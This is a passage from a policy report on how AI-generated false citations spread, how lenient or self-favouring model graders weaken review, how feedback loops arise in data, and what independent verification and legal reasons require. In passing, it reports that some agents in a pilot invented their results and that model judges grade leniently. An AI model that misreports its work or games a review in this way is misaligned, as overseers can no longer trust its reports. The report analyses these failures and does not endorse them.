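Press accounts put the share of academic papers with invented references at 0.3% in 2024 and over 2.5% in 2025. Both figures appear in the *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill, who credit them to an earlier analysis, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026). The three researchers checked the titles cited in 17,842 papers from three series of language technology conferences against databases, then searched by hand for titles that had no match. They found that 20 of the 7,236 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 of the 10,606 from 2025 (2.59%) cited at least one non-existent work. The press figures therefore describe only one field, and applying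 them to all of science omits that qualification.

Other researchers have covered more fields. For the *Nature* feature, Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software, screened just over 4,000 publications from five large publishers. The journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and confirmed that 65 cited something that did not seem to exist. If 65 in every 4,000 publications from 2025 had this problem, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. Maxim Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

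*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, based on 111 million references in four collections of papers. Some real references fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure journals, so the researchers used the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

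| Source | What it counts | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers at language-technology conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications from five large publishers | not measured | 1.6% (2025) |
| Zhao and colleagues | References in SSRN preprints | baseline (before ChatGPT) | 1.91% above baseline (August 2025) |

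The last row is the most relevant to policy because SSRN hosts working papers in the social sciences and law. That row counts references instead of papers. At that rate, a working paper with 50 references would contain about one hallucinated reference on average.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) says that Topaz and colleagues may have found a lower figure partly because they checked only references with a standard identifier. It adds that their study does not prove that a language model produced each false reference. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. All of these estimates are rough, but those covering more than one year show a steep rise.

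There is also direct evidence that writers reuse false references. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a non-existent paper about attacks on language models, and that more than one real paper cited it. In another case, databases held faulty details about a real work, and these had spread to hundreds of later citations.

The best-documented false reference is an article on education and data attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson never wrote it, and he traced its spread in a post summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). The false reference had 43 citations in Google Scholar when the librarian Aaron Tay examined it. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* explains how a search engine can help a false reference spread. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to a document, it may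 create a record from the reference itself. The record has no abstract or text, but it collects citations like any other, and a hurried writer can mistake it for a paper that is hard to obtain.

Tay then asked the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the article. It wrongly confirmed that the article existed and, as evidence, pointed to a web page from another journal that had cited the false reference. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post exposing it.

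Two other explanations make this case less clear. People may have started the error, since some papers that cite the article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, although Tay doubts that those dates are reliable. Some writers may also have received the same false reference independently from a model instead of copying it. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises an argument that models combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. Each of these citations would still make the article look more real to the next person who searched for it.

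Existing safeguards stop only some false references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv, a repository of preprints (papers posted before peer review), pass its moderation. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Their method can miss false references that have already spread, because it accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar shows the same title cited in several papers.

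Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn these false references from their training data, but Tay thinks this is unlikely because each one makes up a tiny fraction of the text. Web search is a more immediate risk, since a single page was enough to mislead ChatGPT in Tay's test. Tools that search only a curated index are safer.

The evidence for this mechanism is strong in academic publishing, where researchers have seen false references enter the record and gather new citations. In policymaking, it is well documented that several governments have published reports with invented sources, but only inferred that later policy documents rely on them. The inference is plausible because government reports have no equivalent of a citation index for tracing the copies.

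### When models review models

Suppose a ministry has one model draft its evidence reviews and another grade them. If the grader tends to score machine-written text higher than human-written text, the reviews will get high marks, and the ministry may automate more of them without anyone having read one closely.

Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favor machine-written text. They collected descriptions of 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films, with one description of each item written by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human and machine versions. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, at rates of 77% to 95%, while people chose them 36% of the time.

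*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether models prefer machine-written text in general or only their own. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, and after adjusting for differences between the models, they favoured their own text by an extra 1.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6. The study could easily have detected a five-point preference but not a two-point one. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the answer bears on its business. The five models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

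Researchers who used other tasks did find favouritism. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most judge models favoured text from themselves or their model family more than human raters did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found self-preference, though it was weaker in larger models. Żatuchin reviews a study in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers, where eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. He also cites evidence that strong models often prefer their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers are right, not because the models are biased.

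The effect seems to depend heavily on the setting. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review and found that model reviewers accepted 78% of machine-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. But in the APE tournament, a model judge usually chose the human paper. In both cases the human and machine papers differed in quality, so neither result measures bias by itself.

Machine reviewers' leniency towards all papers may be a bigger problem than favouritism towards those written with AI help. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared machine-written and human reviews of the same papers at a large AI conference. The machine reviews gave higher ratings to every kind of paper, without especially favouring those written with AI help. The gap was widest for weak papers, some of which would have been accepted by the machine reviewers but rejected by people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*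 (2026) also found higher ratings in machine reviews. Phrases such as "highly recommend" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

Even without a preference for machine text, a lenient grader can mislead a ministry as much as a biased one. Suppose 20 of 100 automated reviews have a serious flaw, and the grader passes 15 of those 20 along with all 80 sound ones. The ministry sees a pass rate of 95%, but only 80% of the reviews are sound.

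People who review with AI help may behave more like human reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of a real conference in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

The evidence is therefore good that some models grade too generously, fairly good that older models shared a taste for machine-written text, and mixed on whether a model favours its own. None of these studies measured whether good marks from a model led an organisation to rely on models more. A ministry could measure leniency by having people grade a random sample of the same reviews without seeing the model's marks. (The next section deals with errors that models have in common.)

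### When a policy decides which data exist

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where to send patrols. Officers then find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically how this feedback loop can go wrong.

In a simplified model, a city has two districts, A and B, and one police officer, whose time it aims to divide in proportion to actual crime. An urn holds balls labelled A or B, in proportion to each district's recorded crimes. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball for that district.

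Even if both districts have the same crime rate, the urn generally does not settle at half and half, as it should. Its long-run mixture is random, with odds that depend only on the balls it held at the start. If it started with one ball for each district, every split is equally likely. The city could end up sending the officer to district A on 80% of days, with records that seem to justify doing so.

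Now suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If p is A's current share of the balls, then

A's share of new balls = (0.10 × p) ÷ (0.10 × p + 0.11 × (1 − p))

When half the balls in the urn belong to A, 47.6% of the new balls belong to A, which is its correct share of crime. But once A's share of the urn falls to 47.6%, only 45.2% of the new balls belong to A, because the officer now goes there less often. A's share keeps falling, and in the long run the officer always ends up going only to B, though the drift would be slow with rates this close.

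Using crime reports from residents reduces the problem, because these reports do not depend on where officers were sent. Ensign and colleagues illustrate this by dividing patrols between the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the district with more recorded incidents should get 56.7% of the patrols. In a simulation that used only crimes discovered by police, its share rose to 100%. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, their formula gives it about 60%, which is much closer but still too high.

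Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the crime to the urn only if that ball is for the other district. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the city ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. In general, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is

- for A: p × (A's crime rate) × (1 − p)
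- for B: (1 − p) × (B's crime rate) × p

The factor p × (1 − p) appears in both lines, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates, regardless of where the officer has been going. Survey statisticians use the same idea when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. The correction changes only the data that enter the software, so a city could apply it to a commercial product without access to its code. In simulations with PredPol, a system used by the Los Angeles police, the corrected predictions were noisy but centered on the right share.

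The correction assumes that officers discover crimes at the true rate in each district. If they search people more aggressively in district A, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there. The researchers warn that their correction may not work when discovered and reported crimes do not reflect actual crime.

This mechanism has the clearest theory of the four, but the evidence for it consists of a proof and simulations. The paper's abstract says the loop has been shown empirically. Its introduction cites Lum and Isaac (2016) as showing that the loop can happen, but that study also simulated patrols, using real crime records and an artificial population of drug users. To show that a real police force went through the loop, researchers would need its patrol records and a measure of crime that did not come from patrols.

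A similar problem can arise whenever officials see outcomes only for the cases they select. A benefits office learns about fraud only in the claims it investigates, and a parole board learns only whether the people it releases reoffend. If a model picks those cases, its later training data will reflect its earlier picks.

### What interrupts the loops

A false output can keep gaining trust only while nobody with other information challenges it, and public exposure is one such challenge. The South African minister withdrew a whole draft policy within weeks of its publication, and arXiv now threatens authors who submit unchecked machine output with a one-year ban, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. But a miscoded table rarely causes a scandal, so exposure does less to correct misplaced trust in automated coding or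 estimation.

Sometimes the person named in a false reference exposes it. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a dentistry paper had cited him, but he did not recognise the title of the cited work. He reported it in January 2026 and the journal corrected it in March, according to Naddaf and Quill. A false reference can be caught this way only if it names a real person, and Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references were 22% less likely than real ones to name an author with a publication record.

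It is unclear how much publishers' own checks help. The head of Grounded AI told *Nature* that his software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. He sells the software, and his claim seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that 85.3% of hallucinated references in preprints remained in the journal versions. Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that reached a journal, so their sample would miss papers that editors rejected for their references.

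Outside data can break a loop if the system being checked did not help to produce them. Residents' crime reports partly do this in the policing model. A ministry that uses a model to find failing schools could compare the schools it flags with the results of a national test that every pupil takes, whether or not the model flagged their school. Rival analysts, such as an opposition party or a university, can also help because they have no stake in the ministry's tool and may look where the ministry did not, if they can obtain the data.

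Random audits are the most dependable remedy because they don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. Suppose a benefits office finds fraud in 12% of 900 claims flagged by a model, and in 10 of 100 claims chosen at random. The model may be doing hardly better than chance. A sample of 100 is too small to be sure, since the true rate of fraud among all claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. But without the random sample, the office would have had nothing to compare the 12% with, and might have taken it as a success and flagged more claims. Random audits are also an easy target for cuts, because most of them find no fraud.

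## What independent verification requires

Independent verification is a check by someone whose access, methods, errors and interests do not depend on the producer's. A benefits office that audits a random sample of its own claims can learn how often its model is wrong, but a claimant's lawyer has to trust the office's report of the result. What an independent check can establish depends on the kind of check and on what the producer has released.

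### What each check needs and leaves open

A source check requires the least of the four checks introduced earlier. The checker needs only the full text of the cited work and, for a long report, a page number. This check can expose every kind of citation failure, from an invented work to a qualification left out of the citing text, but it cannot expose an error in the source itself.

Computational reproduction needs the data, the code and a record of the software that ran it. Matching results show only that the reported numbers came from those files. The files are often missing. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe an economics journal that required authors to share their data. Only 68 of 266 articles had the required entry in the journal's archive, and researchers could reproduce 14 of 62 empirical studies.

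Robustness testing requires the same data and a checker who knows the subject. It can show how unusual a result is among those from defensible alternative analyses (measured by the m-value), but it cannot reveal a flaw that all of them share, such as reliance on a survey that only the better-run schools answered.

Replication needs new data, which usually take money and years to collect. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, spent eight years trying to repeat 193 experiments from 53 cancer biology papers, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams. It managed to repeat 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. A ministry that has already banned phones in every school has to look abroad for new evidence, where schools may not be comparable.

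### The spreadsheet behind the debt paper

In "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped 20 advanced economies by their public debt in each year from 1946 to 2009. Growth averaged between 2.8% and 4.1% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was higher. The paper soon influenced policy. A 2013 budget plan by the American congressman Paul Ryan, which the House of Representatives passed, cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth, according to Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*

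As a graduate student, Thomas Herndon repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online with full sources, but had not specified the exact series, years and methods they used. On 4 April 2013 they sent him their working spreadsheet. With it, Herndon and his two co-authors came close to the published figures and could see how those figures had been calculated. They posted a critique on 15 April, and its published version put average growth at 2.2% when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP.

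Part of the difference came from a spreadsheet formula that mistakenly averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This error alone lowered the growth figure by only about 0.3 percentage points.

The calculation also excluded four or five years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when their debt was above 90%. New Zealand's economy grew by an average of about 5% a year in its four missing years. The paper did not mention these exclusions. The calculation included US figures for the same period, when the US economy was mostly shrinking.

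The choice of weights made the most difference. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth over each country's high-debt years, then gave every country equal weight. Suppose one country spends a single year with debt above 90% of GDP and shrinks by 8%, while another spends 19 years there and grows by 2% a year. Weighting the countries equally gives average growth of −3%, while weighting the years equally gives 1.5%.

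In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) thanked their critics and corrected the formula. But in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, a reply published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they denied that the error significantly affected the paper's central message. The original paper had also reported medians, which its errors distorted less. Median growth was 2.9% in countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP and 1.5% in countries with more debt, according to *Reinhart and Rogoff Release Errata*, a summary by the American budget watchdog CRFB.

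Access to the spreadsheet did not settle the argument about weights, because both sides had reasonable arguments. Counting years equally lets a country with decades of high debt dominate the average, while counting countries equally gives one bad year in one place as much influence as two decades somewhere else. The spreadsheet also could not show whether high debt slows growth or the reverse, which can happen because a recession reduces tax revenue and raises public spending. Herndon and colleagues set this problem aside and adopted the original paper's assumption that debt slows growth. Pollin (2014) was still answering objections the following January, in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

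### Access, method, interest and error

A checker has independent access if she can get the data and code without the producer's permission, for example from a public archive. Herndon lacked it because, until April 2013, he needed the cooperation of the people whose work he was checking, and less willing authors might have refused.

An independent verifier needs a method of her own. Rerunning Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have produced the same −0.1% average growth rate for high-debt countries. Herndon and colleagues found the problems by examining how the spreadsheet calculated its averages and then calculating them differently.

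A checker's interests affect what she looks for and what she reports. Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review behind the firm's assurance that its Australian findings still stood. A rival may look harder for faults than a neutral party would, but also gains by exaggerating them. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics*, pointed out that journalists had received the critique at the same time as they did. By then, outsiders could check the arithmetic themselves, so they did not have to trust either side.

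It is harder for an outsider to tell whether reviewers' errors are independent. Two honest people with separate access and no stake in the answer can still overlook the same mistake.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a report. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But some errors are harder to spot than others, so two reviewers will usually miss the same ones more often than that. If each misses a share q of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then

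share that both miss = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same error 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, of the time. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 20. The second catches 16 of those if the reviewers' misses are unrelated, but only 8 if they correlate at 0.5.

A ministry can estimate the correlation between two reviewers' misses by planting errors in drafts and giving both reviewers the same drafts. If each reviewer misses 10 of 50 planted errors, including six that both miss, the correlation is 0.5.

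Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

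Models from the same company agreed more than others, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the first model's remaining mistakes. Using models from two companies does not guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models overstates the accuracy of weaker ones, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

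These agreement rates cannot be used directly in the formula, because they describe which wrong answer two models choose, not how often they fail on the same question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people.

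If two reviewers each missed 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.77, both would miss about 16%, and the second would hardly be worth paying for. That correlation is probably too high for reviewers. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even between forecasters who reason differently, but whether a reviewer misses a spreadsheet mistake doesn't depend on such events.

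Voting among models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. A ministry could have a person settle each question on which several models disagree. This would catch far more errors than a vote, but the person might have a lot to read.

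### What a machine analysis has to disclose

To check an automated analysis, an outsider needs everything that Herndon needed and more, because the result also depends on the instructions a model received and the attempts its user threw away. The producer should release:

- the data as the analysis used them, including any documents that a model read and the label it gave to each;
- the code that prepared the data and calculated every reported number;
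- the full prompts, including standing instructions and any persona;
- the exact model version, its settings and the agent program that ran it;
- the logs of each step the agent took and each time a person intervened;
- the discarded runs, with the reason for dropping each one.

Many reports name only the model, which can mislead readers because the program that runs the model also affects the results. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce results from published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's organisers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the organisers' own agent program and 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 did better in the organisers' program than in Claude Code. Someone who repeated an analysis with the same model in a different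 program could therefore get a different result and wrongly blame the original analyst.

Software should record the logs automatically while the agent works. An agent's own summary of what it did is a poor substitute, since some agents in the pilot by Bertran and colleagues invented their results.

Discarded runs are the hardest item to verify because a producer can simply leave some out. Preregistration helps, and the vendor's billing records could at least reveal how many runs there were. (The next section covers what the law obliges officials to release.)

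### Random output, retired models and confidential data

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different labels each time it is run. If the ministry stores the labels, anyone can reproduce the later steps exactly. To test the labelling itself, the ministry can repeat it several times and report how much the final estimate changes.

Someone then has to decide how much difference is acceptable. CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range those runs implied. But when all three runs gave identical numbers, the range shrank to a single point, and the grading software rejected correct answers because of tiny rounding differences. A ministry would do better to work out in advance how large a difference would change its decision.

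When a vendor retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the labelling, but a checker can still use the stored labels to check the later steps of the analysis. The checker can also have a newer model label the same documents, then compare both sets of labels with a sample coded by people to see which model made fewer mistakes. A ministry can avoid the problem by using a model that it can download and keep, though such models are often less capable than the best commercial ones. Data can disappear too. CORE-Bench had to drop one paper because the paper's code downloaded a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. An archived copy of the dataset would have prevented this.

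When data are confidential, a trusted third party, such as a national audit office, can run the code on the real records in a secure setting and certify that it produces the published numbers. Christophe Pérignon and colleagues argued for this kind of certification in *Science* in 2019. The certificate shows only that the results can be reproduced, unless the certifier also has the time and permission to try other analyses. The ministry can also publish its code with synthetic data, so that outsiders can read and run it, although they will get different numbers. Prompts and logs may contain personal records, which someone has to remove before release, preferably the certifier rather than the producer.

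### How well AI systems check research

The Institute for Replication, a research network that checks published studies, tested ChatGPT on this work in 2024. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

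Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT for the reasoning and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves. The main models available were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Average result | Human only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
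| Minutes taken, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI assistance made no clear difference to reproduction, but human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly built variable. The size of the gap is uncertain because results varied widely between teams, and human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata did especially well. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that people look less closely when a machine is helping.

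Every kind of team missed most of the known errors in its paper. On average, a team missed about 85%, far more than the 20% in the example of two reviewers. If two reviewers each missed 85% of errors, about 72% would get past both, even if their misses were unrelated.

Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound because participants used models from 2024 through a chat window. Agents have since become much better at reproduction. The best score on the CORE-Bench test was around 20% when it was created, and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached 78% in December 2025. The organisers then checked its failures by hand, accepted eight answers that had been wrongly rejected, and removed a paper with a dead link. This raised the score to 95%, with only two tasks failed, and they declared the test solved. This was still the top result on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*,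 in May 2026. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar success rate for Claude Code on social science papers.

These scores measure how well agents reproduce results. They do not show whether agents have become equally good at finding errors in code that runs without trouble, the task on which the 2024 teams did worst. People had already reproduced most of the results in both tests.

*How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall 2026) reports a more detailed audit of a machine-made study. In 2020, the political scientist Andrew Hall and three colleagues published a study finding that conducting elections by mail gives neither American party an advantage. In January 2026, Hall had Claude Code reproduce that study and extend it from 2018 to 2024, which took less than an hour. Graham Straus, a doctoral student, then rebuilt the new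 data by hand.

Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly. It gave the correct starting date for 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted a new voting system based on mail ballots. It failed to collect several races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, but this had little effect on the estimates. Claude estimated that mail voting raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points and turnout by 2.6 points, while Straus estimated 0.4 and 2.3 points. Neither estimate for the Democratic share was statistically significant.

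How the policy was defined had a larger effect than these mistakes. California mailed a ballot to every voter in 2020, including those in counties that had not adopted the new system, and later made this permanent. If the study is about universal mail voting, every county in California should be counted as having it from 2020. When Straus repeated the analysis on that basis, the estimated effect on the Democratic share rose to 0.9 points. That definition also leaves the new elections without a comparison group, because every county in the three states was already voting by mail. As with the weights in the debt paper, a perfect reproduction would not have revealed the problem.

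Two checkers who rely on the same ambiguous source are not independent, even if one is human. In the audit, the one county Claude got wrong was Imperial County, which it recorded as having adopted the system by 2024. Straus initially made the same mistake because the state's website was unclear, and corrected it only after reading a press release about the county's vote in July 2025.

Claude did worse where it had to design new analyses. Hall had asked for a comparison of the effect before and after 2018, but Claude did not carry it out. He had also asked for a test without the 2020 elections, but Claude left out 2024 instead. According to one part of the paper, the analysis used only California counties that eventually adopted the system, but the code included others. Claude kept such poor records that Straus could not work out exactly what it had done there.

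Straus and Hall conclude that Claude did "a remarkably good job" on the main results. Hall had a stake in that conclusion because he co-wrote the original study and ran the experiment, though Straus did the checking separately. Readers don't have to rely on either man's opinion, because the audit reports the races each side counted and the estimates they obtained.

### Whether checking can keep pace

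Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that fast publication and weak standards in AI research leave policymakers unable to tell sound findings from noise. Publications have grown in other fields too. Between 2019 and 2024, the annual number rose by 72% in computer science and 34% in economics, and most of that growth came before agents could write papers.

Human checking is expensive by comparison. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's checks. At $365 each, reproducing the 1,000 papers Project APE had produced by April would cost $365,000. Hall released the vote-by-mail paper on 3 January, after less than an hour of machine work, and Straus's audit is dated five days later.

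One reply is that machines also make checking cheaper. In *Can AI vibe research replace social science?*, an interview with Hall, Grossmann asks whether AI will bring a flood of poor papers and reviews or make replication and robustness tests easier. Reproduction has already become cheaper. The best run on CORE-Bench cost $87.16 in total, or about $2 a paper. At that rate, a machine could attempt to reproduce all 1,000 APE papers for about $2,000.

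That comparison understates the cost of automated checking, because CORE-Bench excludes papers whose code takes more than 45 minutes to run and covers only some of each paper's results. A checking agent must also work without seeing the published numbers, since the agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested sometimes copied them. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be far below $365.

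Human checking was already falling behind before AI. The debt paper influenced budgets for nearly three years before any outsider saw its spreadsheet. An AI agent could probably have found the missing rows in minutes, but only with access to the file, which was not public in 2010. Lack of access now limits the checking of such errors more than lack of labour does, and governments could provide that access by releasing the items on the disclosure list.

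Given those items, machines can already confirm that cited works exist, rerun code, compare a paper's description of its methods with the code, and try hundreds of other analyses. A ministry could require all of these checks before anyone reads a draft. It should run them with a different model from the one that wrote the analysis, although the evidence on shared errors suggests that this will help less than it seems. People would then have to check a random sample of what the machine passed to find out how much it misses.

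The claim that checking cannot keep up is much stronger for checks that depend on knowledge or records outside the files. Deciding what counts as voting by mail requires someone who knows California law. Checking whether head teachers gave the right dates for their phone bans requires a visit, a phone call or the supplier's sales records. Someone also has to get permission to see confidential data, which takes just as long with a faster model.

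Automation has reduced only some of the work of replication. An agent can write the analysis for a second study in an hour, but researchers must still wait a year for next year's test scores and recruit schools for a new randomised trial. A ministry can fund only a few such replications, so it makes sense to reserve them for the analyses on which the most money or the most people depend. Choosing which analyses to replicate before their results are known prevents the ministry from exempting findings it likes.

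## What officials must be able to show for a decision

A ministry can usually choose how much of an analysis to release, but it has less choice when its decision deprives someone of money or a right, because that person can go to court and demand the reasons. Under the duty to give reasons, a public body must have actually considered its grounds when it decided, and must state them so that others can examine them.

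Officials can fail this duty by giving a reason that is false, that they invented after the decision, or that nobody reviewed. Automated analysis makes all three failures easier. A language model can cite a study that doesn't exist, write a justification for a choice already made, or sort thousands of cases by a criterion that no one has defined. American courts dealt with an example of each in 2026.

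### What an American court asks

Many challenges to federal decisions rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in *Hennepin County v. HHS* lists the usual tests. An agency fails if it

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
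- ignored an important part of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it; or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

An agency that reverses its policy must also acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider the people who relied on the old policy. The court does not ask whether the new policy is the best one available.

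The court also considers only the reasons that the agency gave when it acted. Suppose an education department bans phones on the ground that test scores are falling, but they are actually rising. The department's lawyers cannot defend the ban by arguing that it will reduce bullying if nobody considered bullying at the time.

### A false ground: seven footnotes on teenage pregnancy

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and appropriated $101 million for it in 2026. By law, about three-quarters of the grant money (Tier 1) must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest (Tier 2) is for developing and testing new ones.

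On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a funding notice for each tier. Both notices required grantees to teach abstinence and "body literacy", defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later HHS ended nearly all existing grants. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued.

The notices cited seven articles in total. On 4 July, a legal assistant working for the plaintiffs searched for each one online, then checked the contents page of the cited journal issue, and then the authors' publication lists. The results are in a sworn declaration attached to Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

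| Article as HHS cited it | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Hall, on factors contributing to unintended pregnancy (2012) | No such article. HHS gave pages 1–8, but the print articles in that issue start at page 388 |
| Klaus, on abstinence and fertility awareness among at-risk youth (2004) | No such article in the named publisher's online library |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception" (2012) | Not in the cited journal. The two published an article with a similar title elsewhere |
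| Manhart and others, on overlapping sexual partners "Among Adolescents" (2011) | Not in the cited journal. Manhart published an article with a similar title elsewhere, about people aged 18 to 39 |
| Sinai and others, a review of fertility-awareness methods (2012) | Not in the cited journal. Sinai published an article with a similar title elsewhere |
| O'Donnell, on the definition of health promotion (2009) | Exact match |
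| Hebert-Beirne and others, on a pelvic health curriculum in schools (2017) | Exact match |

Even with the correct journal names, the articles would not have supported the claims HHS cited them for. HHS cited the Manhart article on a point about adolescent decision-making, and the altered title made a study of adults look relevant. According to the motion, HHS cited the Sinai article for the claim that girls who receive body literacy education are more likely to remain abstinent. The real article reviews how well certain methods of family planning work.

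All five doubtful references appear in the Tier 1 notice, where the law requires proof that a programme works. The notice cites only one other article, O'Donnell's definition of health promotion, which is not evidence about any programme.

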